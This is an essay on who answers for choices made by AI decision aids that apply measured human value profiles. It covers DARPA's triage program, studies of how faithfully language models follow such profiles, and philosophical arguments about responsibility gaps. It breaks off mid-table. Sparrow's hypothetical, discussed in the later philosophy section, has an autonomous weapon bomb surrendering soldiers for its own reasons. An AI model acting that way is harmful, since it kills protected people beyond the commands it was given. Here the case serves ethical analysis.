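# Who is responsible when an AI decision aid acts on a person's values

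## What a value profile is, and who might answer for its use

A value profile is a set of target settings for how a decision aid should weigh competing considerations, such as fairness or aversion to risk. Researchers build one by presenting a person or small group with hard choices and estimating from the answers how much weight they give each consideration. An AI system that recommends or makes choices according to such a profile is called a value-aligned decision aid. The people who gave the answers may be far away when someone uses the aid, and may never hear of the case. If the choice turns out badly, several people contributed to it, and it is not obvious which of them should answer for it.

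The leading attempt to build aids of this kind is In the Moment, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early, risky research for the US military. DARPA announced the program in March 2022 and started with battlefield triage, which means deciding which wounded people to treat first when there are too few caregivers and supplies for all of them.

A profile consists of decision-maker attributes, measurable traits that predict how a person chooses when experts disagree. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for companies bidding on related research, describes an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decisions. Examples include a person's values and how much information they want before deciding. Two equally skilled surgeons can differ on either.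 DARPA also told bidders that no standard set of attributes exists and that it hoped the research would find one.

*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering a language model with written instructions, uses six attributes for triage: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In one demonstration, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment. With the moral desert setting turned up, the software treated the person who tried to stop the thief first, citing that patient's greater "moral merit". The same model behaved differently without the setting.

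### Decisions without an answer key

Developers usually test an AI system against an answer key. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, people have already agreed on what each picture shows, and a program's error rate is the share it gets wrong. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals, starts from the observation that some decisions have no such key. DARPA uses "difficult" only for decisions where trusted people frequently disagree, no right answer exists, time and resources are short, and values conflict.

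Some of that disagreement comes from not knowing what will happen. But DARPA also lists uncertainty about how to value outcomes that everyone can foresee, and better instruments would not reduce that uncertainty. Two surgeons who agreed on every patient's chances could still disagree about whether to spend an hour on one person who will probably die or on three who will probably live anyway.

The definition combines two claims: that experts disagree, and that the question has no right answer. Experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer, because one of them is mistaken or because the law has settled the matter regardless of what they prefer. The difference matters a great deal for blame. Nobody can fault a medic for missing a right answer if there isn't one. But if a medic breaks a settled rule, it is no defense that respected colleagues would have broken it too.

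Matt Turek, the first manager of DARPA's In the Moment program, borrowed from medical imaging a way to test software without an answer key. He explained it in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in different places, so researchers collect many drawings and check whether the software's line falls within the spread. In the Moment applies the same test to choices. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an organ has a real edge that the radiologists' lines roughly indicate, and it is far from clear that a spread of moral preferences indicates anything comparable. A choice inside the range is one that some trusted person might make, but that falls well short of making it justified.

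Turek also drew a contrast with self-driving cars, where the maker can fix how much weight the car gives to risk during simulated training, because the rules of the road rarely change. A commander's intentions change from one situation to the next, so DARPA wanted settings that people could alter. Someone then has to choose those settings, a decision that people in the field would not face with a fixed design.

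### How In the Moment works

DARPA's ITM program measures trust, in the narrow sense of a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm, rather than correctness. Engineers normally try to earn trust with low error rates. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the alternative of encoding human characteristics, such as risk tolerance or rule following, in an algorithm and testing whether people delegate more readily to one that shares theirs. DARPA hypothesizes that they do, but people's willingness to trust an algorithm doesn't show that it deserves their trust.

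The 2022 plan begins with perhaps three to five experts whom the military already trusts with such decisions. Each works alone through realistic scenarios and answers "probes", mostly forced choices between a few options, with several hundred questions at most. Researchers convert the answers into positions in an "attribute space", whose axes might run from risk-seeking to risk-averse, or from holding out for the best option to settling for a good enough one. The experts need not agree, so their positions form a distribution. The algorithm then answers the same probes and receives an alignment score, notionally between 0 and 1, for how close it comes to that distribution. Getting a model to choose according to a target, and to do so reliably, is a separate engineering problem.

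DARPA planned two phases. The first would last 24 months and cover triage by small units far from a hospital, with the algorithm required to match the largest cluster within the group of experts. The second would last 18 months and cover mass-casualty events, with the algorithm required to match a particular individual. A possible third phase of 12 months would adapt the technology for a government customer. Evaluators would show triage professionals unlabelled decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm without the attributes, and a human, then ask which decision-maker they would delegate to. The target was a 60% preference for the aligned algorithm over the baseline in Phase 1, rising to 85% in Phase 2 (80% elsewhere in the same document).

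In June 2023, DARPA named its teams in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology would measure the attributes of human decision-makers. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms, and CACI International would run the evaluation. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and the Institute for Defense Analyses took on policy, including legal and ethical advice. The policy work was also meant to produce a draft certification model, a procedure for judging who would benefit from such a system and when adopting it is appropriate.

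The second phase has departed from the plan. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, it began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where a defender must trade off the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) described that work as under way in January 2026; on the original timetable, the phase would have run until about October. DARPA is also paying for more basic work on the attributes themselves. In April 2026, CoVar (2026), a small contractor, announced an award under the related research call.

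### Recommending and acting

Armed forces have used decision support systems since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) defines them as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers. It places them in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe decisions in combat. Such a system can generate and rank courses of action, but a person still picks one.

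When a system acts on delegated authority, a person hands over a class of decisions in advance, and the system then settles each case without that person's approval. DARPA's In the Moment program aims at this arrangement. Its founding document uses the term "human-off-the-loop" for decisions that no person approves or supervises individually, and DARPA ruled out proposals that needed a human to make the difficult decisions, whether in evaluation or in operational use. Turek was less strict in 2023, and expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a human could override. DARPA's *SBIR*, the 2025 call for bids from small businesses, covers systems that work "with, for, or in place of human decision-makers".

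The same software and the same profile can therefore be used in either way, but the last human decision differs. With a recommending aid, that decision is about a particular patient, while with a delegated system it is about patients in general and is made perhaps weeks before any of them is hurt.

### The four parties

Four parties contribute to the result when a decision aid applies a value profile. The profile source is the person or group whose values the researchers measured. The configuring authority is the commander or office that chooses or approves the profile the aid uses. The operator uses the aid in a particular case and accepts, changes or rejects its recommendation. The developer is the organisation that builds the aid, including the underlying model and the method that applies the profile.

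In practice "the developer" is often several organisations. The In the Moment programme divides the measuring and the building among four companies, and Kitware publishes its decision-makers as open-source software, so an outside group that adapts the code also becomes a developer. A profile source can also be hard to identify. When an algorithm matches the largest cluster in a group of experts, it leaves out the views of those outside the cluster, and possibly none of those inside it would recognise the result as their own view.

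DARPA offered two examples of long-term use that divide the roles very differently. In one, soldiers with limited medical training conduct triage with an aid modelled on a carefully chosen group of experienced experts, whose standard would apply across the whole force. Here the operator is not the profile source and may know little about the people who are. DARPA had the same situation in mind in 2025 when it noted that novices often face highly complex decisions because no leader or technical expert is available on the battlefield.

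The other example concerns the head of a combat support hospital, perhaps a colonel trained as a trauma surgeon. Before anyone uses the system, developers tune it to this one person through a series of questions and answers. If the colonel also approves the profile and puts the system to work, the colonel is the profile source, the configuring authority and, so far as a fully autonomous system has one, the operator. DARPA expected that such a leader "would likely be held responsible" for decisions in the hospital, including those of any autonomous system, because of the leader's position, authorities and training. It treated the match in values as what would make the colonel willing to rely on the system, not as a reason for holding the colonel responsible. For the soldiers in the first example, DARPA named nobody who would be responsible.

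DARPA hoped that service members might one day answer the probes themselves in the field, as the last step before accepting a system. A medic who did so would both supply the profile and use it, though a commander might still have to approve it.

### What it means to be responsible

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped to bring it about. They are morally responsible if it is fair to praise or blame them for it. A person or organisation is legally responsible if the law imposes a punishment, a duty to pay or some other liability on them. Legal responsibility does not always require moral fault. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's carelessness. A person is accountable if they owe someone else an explanation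 of what happened and face consequences if that explanation is inadequate.

A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial helps cause the patient's injury and is probably not to blame for it, but will still have to account for it to the hospital. An institution can make someone accountable in advance by appointing them, but it cannot make them blameworthy that way. DARPA's remark about the hospital commander is a prediction about what institutions will do and does not settle the moral question.

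In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the moral burden must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Filler draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "dirty hands", that leaders may have to use violence to prevent a greater evil and still be responsible for the wrong that remains. A commander who refuses a system that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may also have dirty hands. Filler is writing about lethal decisions, and a medic who chooses between patients uses no force. The argument applies less directly to the medic, but the idea that someone can make a defensible choice and still have something to answer for carries over well enough.

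Philosophers usually blame a person only if the person had control over the act and knew what they were doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that an act is not voluntary if it is done by force or from ignorance. A person has control if they could have acted otherwise, or at least could have responded to a reason for doing so. The knowledge required includes roughly what may come of the act. Both conditions come in degrees. For example, a medic under fire with ten seconds to decide has some control, but less than a surgeon with an hour. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have been expected to know better, so it does not excuse a commander who approves a profile without reading it.

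Value-aligned aids make these conditions harder to apply because different people may have the control and the knowledge. The person who can stop a choice may not know which values produced it. The person who supplied those values knows them best but may have no way to stop the choice.

### Two casualties

In one imagined case, a medic with a value-aligned decision aid reaches two wounded people and can treat only one of them first. Casualty A is a gravely wounded enemy fighter, and Casualty B is a less badly wounded friendly soldier. The aid recommends B, the medic accepts the recommendation and treats B, and A dies.

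The profile may have called for favouring one's own side, in which case the aid did what its settings required. Or the profile may have called for treating the worse wounded first, and the aid departed from it. Or poor information may have led the aid to underestimate A's wounds. The medic may have known which of these had happened, or may have seen only a name on a screen. It is also uncertain whether A would have lived if the medic had gone to A first, so even causal responsibility for the death is in doubt.

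## How a profile becomes a recommendation, and how faithfully

The aid's recommendation to put the friendly soldier ahead of the enemy fighter took four steps. First, researchers measured a person's attributes from answers to scenarios. Second, someone turned the results into target settings. Third, a developer's software applied the settings to a language model, an AI system that generates text from written instructions. Fourth, the medic received the output as a choice with reasons. People make decisions at every step, and a mistake at any of them can put the same casualty at the top of the medic's screen.

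Profile fidelity is how closely an aid's choices match those its profile implies. It covers only the steps after the profile is made, so if the researchers misjudged the person at the start, a perfectly faithful aid will reproduce their mistake.

### Measuring a person

The researchers make the first choices when they decide which attributes to look for, which scenarios to use and how to score the answers. DARPA had no standard set of attributes to give them, and the teams in its In the Moment program have changed their list several times.

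Soar Technology, one of the companies DARPA hired to do the measuring, ran three studies over twelve months. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires and then answered probe questions as a medic in triage scenarios (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*). One attribute, value of life, is the priority a person gives to saving as many people as possible. Someone who scores high on it might treat several moderately wounded patients before one who is close to death.

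The team estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. It asked far fewer. A trial with 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics used about 12 per attribute, which the team judged too few, and the main study then used six per scenario. To make up for the missing answers, the team used kernel density estimation. This statistical method spreads each answer into a small hump and adds the humps into a smooth curve, which looks much more complete than the evidence behind it.

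One reason to prefer a curve to a single number is that a single number can make a well-matched aid look like a poor match. In an internal test, the researchers built AI decisions to match a target as closely as possible, then scored them against a single-number version of it. Most of the scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale that runs to 1.

Scoring was also a problem in the main study. Participants trusted an AI more when its choices resembled their own on value of life, but the results were weak and inconsistent for quality of life, the priority given to patients who will function well afterwards. The team then re-scored the same answers by comparing them with those of a larger calibration group, and the link with trust appeared for both attributes. The second method may well be better, but the researchers adopted it after seeing the first results. One set of answers can also yield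 two different profiles of the same person, depending on the scoring method.

Cohn and colleagues also assume that a person's attributes stay fixed while behaviour varies. A medic who cares most about saving many lives may turn to the most critical patients once enough others are safe, and the team treats this as the same value in a new situation. That is plausible for this medic, but under this assumption little could count as evidence that someone's values have changed since they were measured.

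There is some evidence that people's answers predict how they act. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that written assessments predicted what people did in a much freer virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used the same methods with military medics in October 2025. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trial but gives no results.

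### Turning the answers into settings

A simplified version of the two-casualty case shows how much can depend on one setting. Suppose that an aid scores each casualty from 0 to 1 on medical urgency and on affiliation with the medic's own side. Casualty A, the gravely wounded enemy fighter, scores 0.9 on urgency and 0 on affiliation. Casualty B, the friendly soldier, scores 0.5 and 1. The profile gives affiliation a weight *w* and urgency the remaining 1 − *w*, and the aid recommends whoever has the higher total:

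A's total = 0.9 × (1 − *w*)

B's total = 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + *w*

A leads by 0.72 to 0.60 when *w* is 0.2, but B leads by 0.70 to 0.54 when *w* is 0.4. The order flips when the totals are equal, at *w* = 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29. A commander comparing a profile weighted at 0.25 with one weighted at 0.35 could not tell from those weights alone that the two profiles put different people first.

A factual error can have the same effect. Suppose the weight stays at 0.2 but the aid underestimates A's wounds and scores them 0.7 for urgency. A's total falls to 0.56, and B ranks higher with 0.60. The medic sees the same result as if someone had raised the weight on affiliation.

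The sum illustrates a trade-off, but language models do not compute it. A model given a profile in its instructions generates text from those instructions and from what it learned in training, and nobody can inspect it and find a weight of 0.29.

Some developers do use arithmetic outside the model, though not this arithmetic. In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) had a model score each option from 0 to 100 on an attribute. Ordinary code then picked the option whose score was nearest the target. One of their scenarios closely resembles the running example. An army medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and non-Americans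 neutrally.

With no target set, the model cited the rules of engagement and chose to treat the enemy. The researchers then set a target of 90 for "ingroup bias", the tendency to favour one's own unit. The model scored treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, and the code chose the soldier. With those scores, any target above 50 would have given the same answer. The calculation left out the severity of the wounds and the rules of engagement because the profile had no target for either. The model could still read the rules in the scenario, but the researchers had asked it only how much ingroup bias each option showed. The result does not show whether a commander could lawfully choose such a setting.

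A target also differs from a weight. Suppose someone enters 0.6 for urgency and 0.4 for affiliation in the running example. If the software treats these as weights, it recommends B, as above. If it treats them as targets and picks the casualty closest to them, it recommends A, which is 0.50 away, while B is 0.61 away. The configuring authority would have approved the same two numbers either way, and the developer's choice of formula would have determined who was treated first.

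Other formats build in other assumptions. In *Where Paths Split* (2026), a user divides a total of 1 between utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The user therefore can't raise both. Kitware's format lets a user set every attribute high, even if no available option would satisfy them all.

The wording matters too. Kitware's researchers used the term "ingroup bias" for what McVay and colleagues call "affiliation focus", with almost the same definition. An officer might well question a setting of 90 for "ingroup bias" but sign off on the same setting for "affiliation focus".

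### Applying the settings to a model

The developer usually chooses how the model uses the profile. The simplest method is prompting, in which the developer adds a written description of the profile to the model's instructions. Another is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on examples so that the profile becomes part of the model. Fine-tuning needs far more examples than a person supplies by answering a few dozen probes. A new profile would also require new training, whereas someone can change a profile in a prompt in seconds.

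Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, provided the first substantial test in this field, using models that are now several generations old. Their Medical Triage Alignment dataset contains 62 scenarios written by cognitive scientists. Each offers a choice between options that show a high or low level of one of the six attributes that *ALIGN* later used:

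- Protocol focus is sticking to the rules even when that seems wasteful.
- Fairness is treating people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions.
- Risk aversion is preferring options whose outcomes vary less.
- Continuing care is staying with a current patient instead of switching to a new one.
- Moral desert is favouring patients with more moral merit.
- Utilitarianism is seeking the best total outcome for the group.

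Two of these definitions conflict, because fairness rules out favouring someone for their past actions and moral desert requires it. The conflict caused no problem in this test because the researchers set one attribute at a time, but it would have to be resolved in a real profile.

Without a profile, the best model in the study, Meta's Llama 2 13B, was about as likely to pick the high option as the low one. When the prompt described an attribute, it chose the matching option 79.6% of the time for high settings and 76.1% for low ones. The researchers then sampled five answers under the desired instructions and five under the opposite instructions, counting the first five as votes for the options chosen and the second five as votes against. Accuracy rose to 83.0% for high settings and 86.4% for low ones. Another model, Falcon 7B, did worse at high settings with the instructions than without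 them.

Even the best system departed from its setting about once in every six or seven choices, on questions designed to have obvious labels. The scenario writers also assigned those labels themselves, so the test measured whether a model followed a description of a value such as fairness, not whether it chose as a particular fair-minded medic would have. Some individual results rest on little evidence, as only three scenarios covered protocol focus.

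A clear label can still mislead, as one scenario in the dataset shows. Six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital. If the doctor treats only three of them, those three have a high chance of survival, and the other three, left to an inexperienced colleague, have a low one. If the doctor shares the work on all six, each has a moderate chance. In the dataset, the first option counts as the risk-averse one. This makes sense statistically. If "high", "moderate" and "low" meant 90%, 50% and 10%, both options would save three people on average, but the number of survivors would vary less under the first. A commander who asked for high risk aversion might well have expected the aid not to leave three people with such poor odds.

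*ALIGN* tested newer models on the same dataset in 2025, using prompts but no vote. Average accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 75.3%. Size made little difference. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 74.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 75.0%. The attribute mattered more. On risk aversion, Llama 3.1 8B matched its setting 50% of the time, no better than with no setting, while Qwen2.5 32B matched its setting 87.5% of the time. A good result for one attribute on one model is therefore weak evidence about any other combination.

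In the *ALIGN* demonstration, a car hit a thief and another person, and the thief had the worse injuries. Without a profile, the model prioritized the thief for that reason. A user can reverse the order by changing one configuration entry, the moral desert setting. The reversal was faithful to the profile because the aid did exactly what the setting required, but it put the less badly injured person first.

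High and low settings are a crude way to describe anyone. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used targets with intermediate values on up to six attributes at once. One test dataset paired questions from Reddit with chatbot replies that crowd workers had rated for values such as care, loyalty and authority. A second covered the style and quality of answers. Prompted models chose the reply nearest the target 52% to 57% of the time, when guessing between two replies would be right half the time. Having a model score the replies and using code to select one raised this to between 58% and 68%.

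Prompting became less accurate as the researchers added attributes, and on the second dataset it was no better than guessing when they set all five. It also did badly with low targets, because models without a profile already lean towards replies that score high on moral values. *Kaleido*, a model trained on data about human values, had the best averages in the *ALIGN* tests, at 80.7% and 82.6% for two sizes, but with graded targets a version of it barely beat guessing. Real people have graded profiles with several attributes, so these weaker results probably better indicate how well such methods could work for them, at least on small open models like those in the study.

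The evaluation team's results are more encouraging. McVay and colleagues found that aligned AI matched its targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline, both on each of the four attributes tested and on four-attribute profiles of actual participants. Military medical personnel preferred to delegate to the aligned system in 85% of forced choices, which was DARPA's target for the second phase. However, an unaligned model is easy to beat, and a preference for one system over another does not show how often either departed from its profile.

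The choice of score can hide such departures. In the triage work with the ingroup bias target, Adams and colleagues reported a 31% average improvement over the baseline. They scored an aid by averaging the attribute values of all its choices and comparing that average with the target. An aid with a target of 50 could favour its own side completely in half of its cases and not at all in the rest. Its average would be 50, so it would get a perfect score even though none of its choices matched the target.

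A newer method alters the model's internal state while it is running. Researchers look for a pattern in the numbers the model computes that goes with a trait such as willingness to take risks, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. In one test in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), adjusting a model's attitude to risk also changed its moral judgment of cheating on an exam. The model had to complete a sentence about cheating, and it wrote that cheating was "absolutely wrong" after an adjustment towards caution and called it "a weak move" after an adjustment towards risk.

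*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that steering may change which requests a model refuses or amplify demographic and political bias, even when the model's overall accuracy looks stable. A developer who checked only the alignment score would miss these side effects. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who rents a closed model cannot use it independently.

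### The values a model has before anyone sets them

A profile covers only a few attributes, so the model relies on defaults to settle every other trade-off. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured one of these defaults in emergency triage. They began with an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. The underlying model might have been bad at medicine, or it might have given too much weight to avoiding unnecessary hospital visits.

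To separate the two, the researchers asked each model in one query how likely a patient was to need emergency care, and in another what the patient should do. Suppose the patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care, and missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. If a needless trip counts as one unit of harm, keeping the patient at home has an expected harm of *p* × *r*, and sending them in has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Sending them in is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). This threshold is about 9% if *r* is 10 and about 91% if *r* is one tenth. By finding the threshold that best fitted a model's recommendations, the researchers could calculate the *r* it was in effect using.

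They did this with 1,248 variants of cases written by physicians, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. They tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three levels of reasoning (how much the model works through a problem before answering), for 18 configurations in total. Each configuration answered first with no stated priority, then with seven cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

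Without a stated priority, the ratios varied widely, from moderately to strongly cautious, between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. Medical ability explained little of the variation in the models' recommendations. In the 576 cases that were not borderline, the leading models the researchers compared gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time.

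Yamin and colleagues conclude that clinicians could not easily have anticipated these default priorities. They infer this from the spread of the results and did not ask any clinicians to predict the priorities, but the inference seems fair. A hospital that switched its model to a different reasoning level could change its triage policy without changing its instructions.

Stating a priority helped some models more than others. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed them closely only when they reasoned first; otherwise they barely shifted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at the extremes.

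In the running example, a muted response like this could change who goes first. If the configuring authority set affiliation at 0.4 but the aid behaved as if it were 0.25, the aid would recommend A, the enemy fighter. That would not be the policy the authority had approved, though many people would prefer the outcome. The authority would discover the mismatch only by testing the aid at several settings.

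The inferred ratios depend on the models' probability estimates, and most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning their estimates did not match how often patients needed emergency care. The ratios therefore show how a model acts on its own estimates and may not match the trade-off patients experience. The researchers propose that a hospital review a modest sample of local cases, choose a cost ratio, and find the threshold that best achieves that ratio for its model. Ordinary code could then apply the threshold. As with Kitware's scoring method, people could inspect the rule that expresses the value judgment, although they would still rely on the model for the numbers it uses.

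The study covered a single trade-off for one patient at a time and was not designed to reproduce any individual's values. It is still the best evidence here on recent, highly capable models, and it gives no reason to assume that a model that understands the medicine will therefore follow a profile.

### The choice and its stated reasons

A recommendation usually reaches the operator with an explanation. In the voting system that Hu and colleagues built, the votes determine the choice, and the software then randomly picks one of the explanations the model wrote for the winning option. The operator reads only that explanation and sees no sign that answers to the opposite instructions helped decide the result.

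The explanation may also contain false statements. In the scenario with six wounded soldiers, the model chose to have the doctor treat three and wrote that this would allow a focus on "the most critical patients". Nothing in the scenario indicated that those three were worse off than the others. A medic at the bedside might catch this mistake, but a commander reviewing the records a month later probably would not.

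Explanations can be more useful when the model only scores the options and code makes the choice. In the ingroup bias example, the stated reason was that the soldier had a closer group affiliation, so the medic can at least see which consideration decided the matter. The reason explains the model's score, and anyone can check with a calculator how the code chose from the scores. But the reason is still text generated by a model and may not reflect how the model arrived at the score.

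A medic may be least likely to question an AI's reasons when they support what the medic already wanted to do. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 263 civilians in which explanations increased trust most among people whose own choices already matched the AI's.

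## The argument that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible

A value-aligned decision aid can put the wrong casualty first, for example by misjudging a wound or departing from its profile, even when nobody wanted that result or was careless. This may create a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused a harm that seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for being blamed. Philosophers developed the argument for such gaps with learning machines and autonomous weapon systems in mind. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

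In many cases, it is clear who is responsible. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator sends one on an unlawful attack, that person has used the machine as a tool for a crime. Oimann (2023) calls these easy cases in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate. In a hard case, the weapon does harm even though no human acted intentionally or carelessly.

### Machines that learn

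The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which asks why people usually have no trouble assigning responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified has control over it and therefore takes on responsibility. Someone who lights a candle in the normal way is responsible if it burns their house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected that.

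Machines that learn while in use do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Nor would better engineering remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

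1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have control over its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

Matthias attributes the errors to the machine but does not discuss whether anyone could blame it. Later philosophers added the premise that nobody could.

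The first premise sets a demanding standard by requiring control over particular behaviour. People routinely blame one another for taking risks whose exact results they could not foresee. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But in another note, Matthias rejects the idea that good statistics settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still happen, and the figure does not identify who should be held responsible for them. The alignment scores that developers report for decision aids are statistics of the same kind.

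Societies already tolerate some harms that are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and the public bears the cost. Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases too common to tolerate, and that people will not stop using the machines.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The system had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to put on trial, and argues:

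1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The people who designed and programmed a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices.
3. The commander who ordered its use is not responsible for them either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. There is no other candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons they might not be at fault. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. Also, the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

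Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who gives the order to fire accepts that risk. Sparrow agrees that this works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including those in use in 2007. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, orders influence what it does without determining it, so the commander would be blamed for a decision they did not control.

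Both steps rely on the general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. As stated, this is too strong, because someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, however freely the killer chose to commit it. Unlike that person, Sparrow's commander did not want the surrendering soldiers dead. This difference is important, but it concerns the commander's intentions and has nothing to do with how autonomous the weapon is.

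As for the weapon, Sparrow argues that an agent is responsible only if punishing it makes sense, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only if people could feel remorse on learning that they had done it to an innocent machine. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would still mean a person's death. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet it, and expects them to remain for the foreseeable future like child soldiers, who make their own choices but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

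The remaining premise, that just war requires someone to be responsible, has a moral and a practical justification. Killing enemies when nobody will answer for their deaths fails to respect them. It treats them "like vermin", in Sparrow's phrase, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, the rule that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians has to apply to somebody, and courts cannot prosecute a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but objects to a weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. Using such a weapon wrongs either the people it kills or the officer the army picks to take the blame. That officer might have less to complain of after agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the robot did, an arrangement known as "blank check" responsibility.

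### Four different gaps

Someone can be blameless and still owe an explanation, so it matters which kind of responsibility has gone missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, summarise along these lines:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody can justly take the blame or the legal liability for a harm.
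- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot understand or explain what happened, because the system is too complex or opaque.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for a decision by a public agency.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware enough of their duties, or not capable or motivated enough to fulfil them. Unlike the other three, it concerns what people should do before any harm occurs.

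Matthias and Sparrow argue mainly for the culpability gap. Either gap can occur without the other. A commander who deliberately sets an aid to favour friendly soldiers may be plainly to blame for what follows, even if the medic who used it does not know why it ranked the enemy fighter second. If a completely transparent aid misread a wound through nobody's fault, the hospital could still explain the error fully to the family.

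### Whether every death needs a culprit

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, dispute two of Sparrow's premises. They begin with his claim that the commander is not responsible, and with his comparison of robots to child soldiers. They point out that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or a robot that is not quite competent to do it.

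That reply works when the commander should have known better than to use the weapon, but not when the weapon was good enough to use and failed anyway. Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can exist in the second case. They compare the weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have given the costs and the dangers. If the bridge falls under a load it should have carried, an engineer, an inspector or a user is at fault. If it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere.

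What they deny is that such a gap makes the weapon wrong to use. For them the test is whether it shares out risk fairly, and they explain it with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 of them can expect to die. Three policies could reduce the toll:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
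| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
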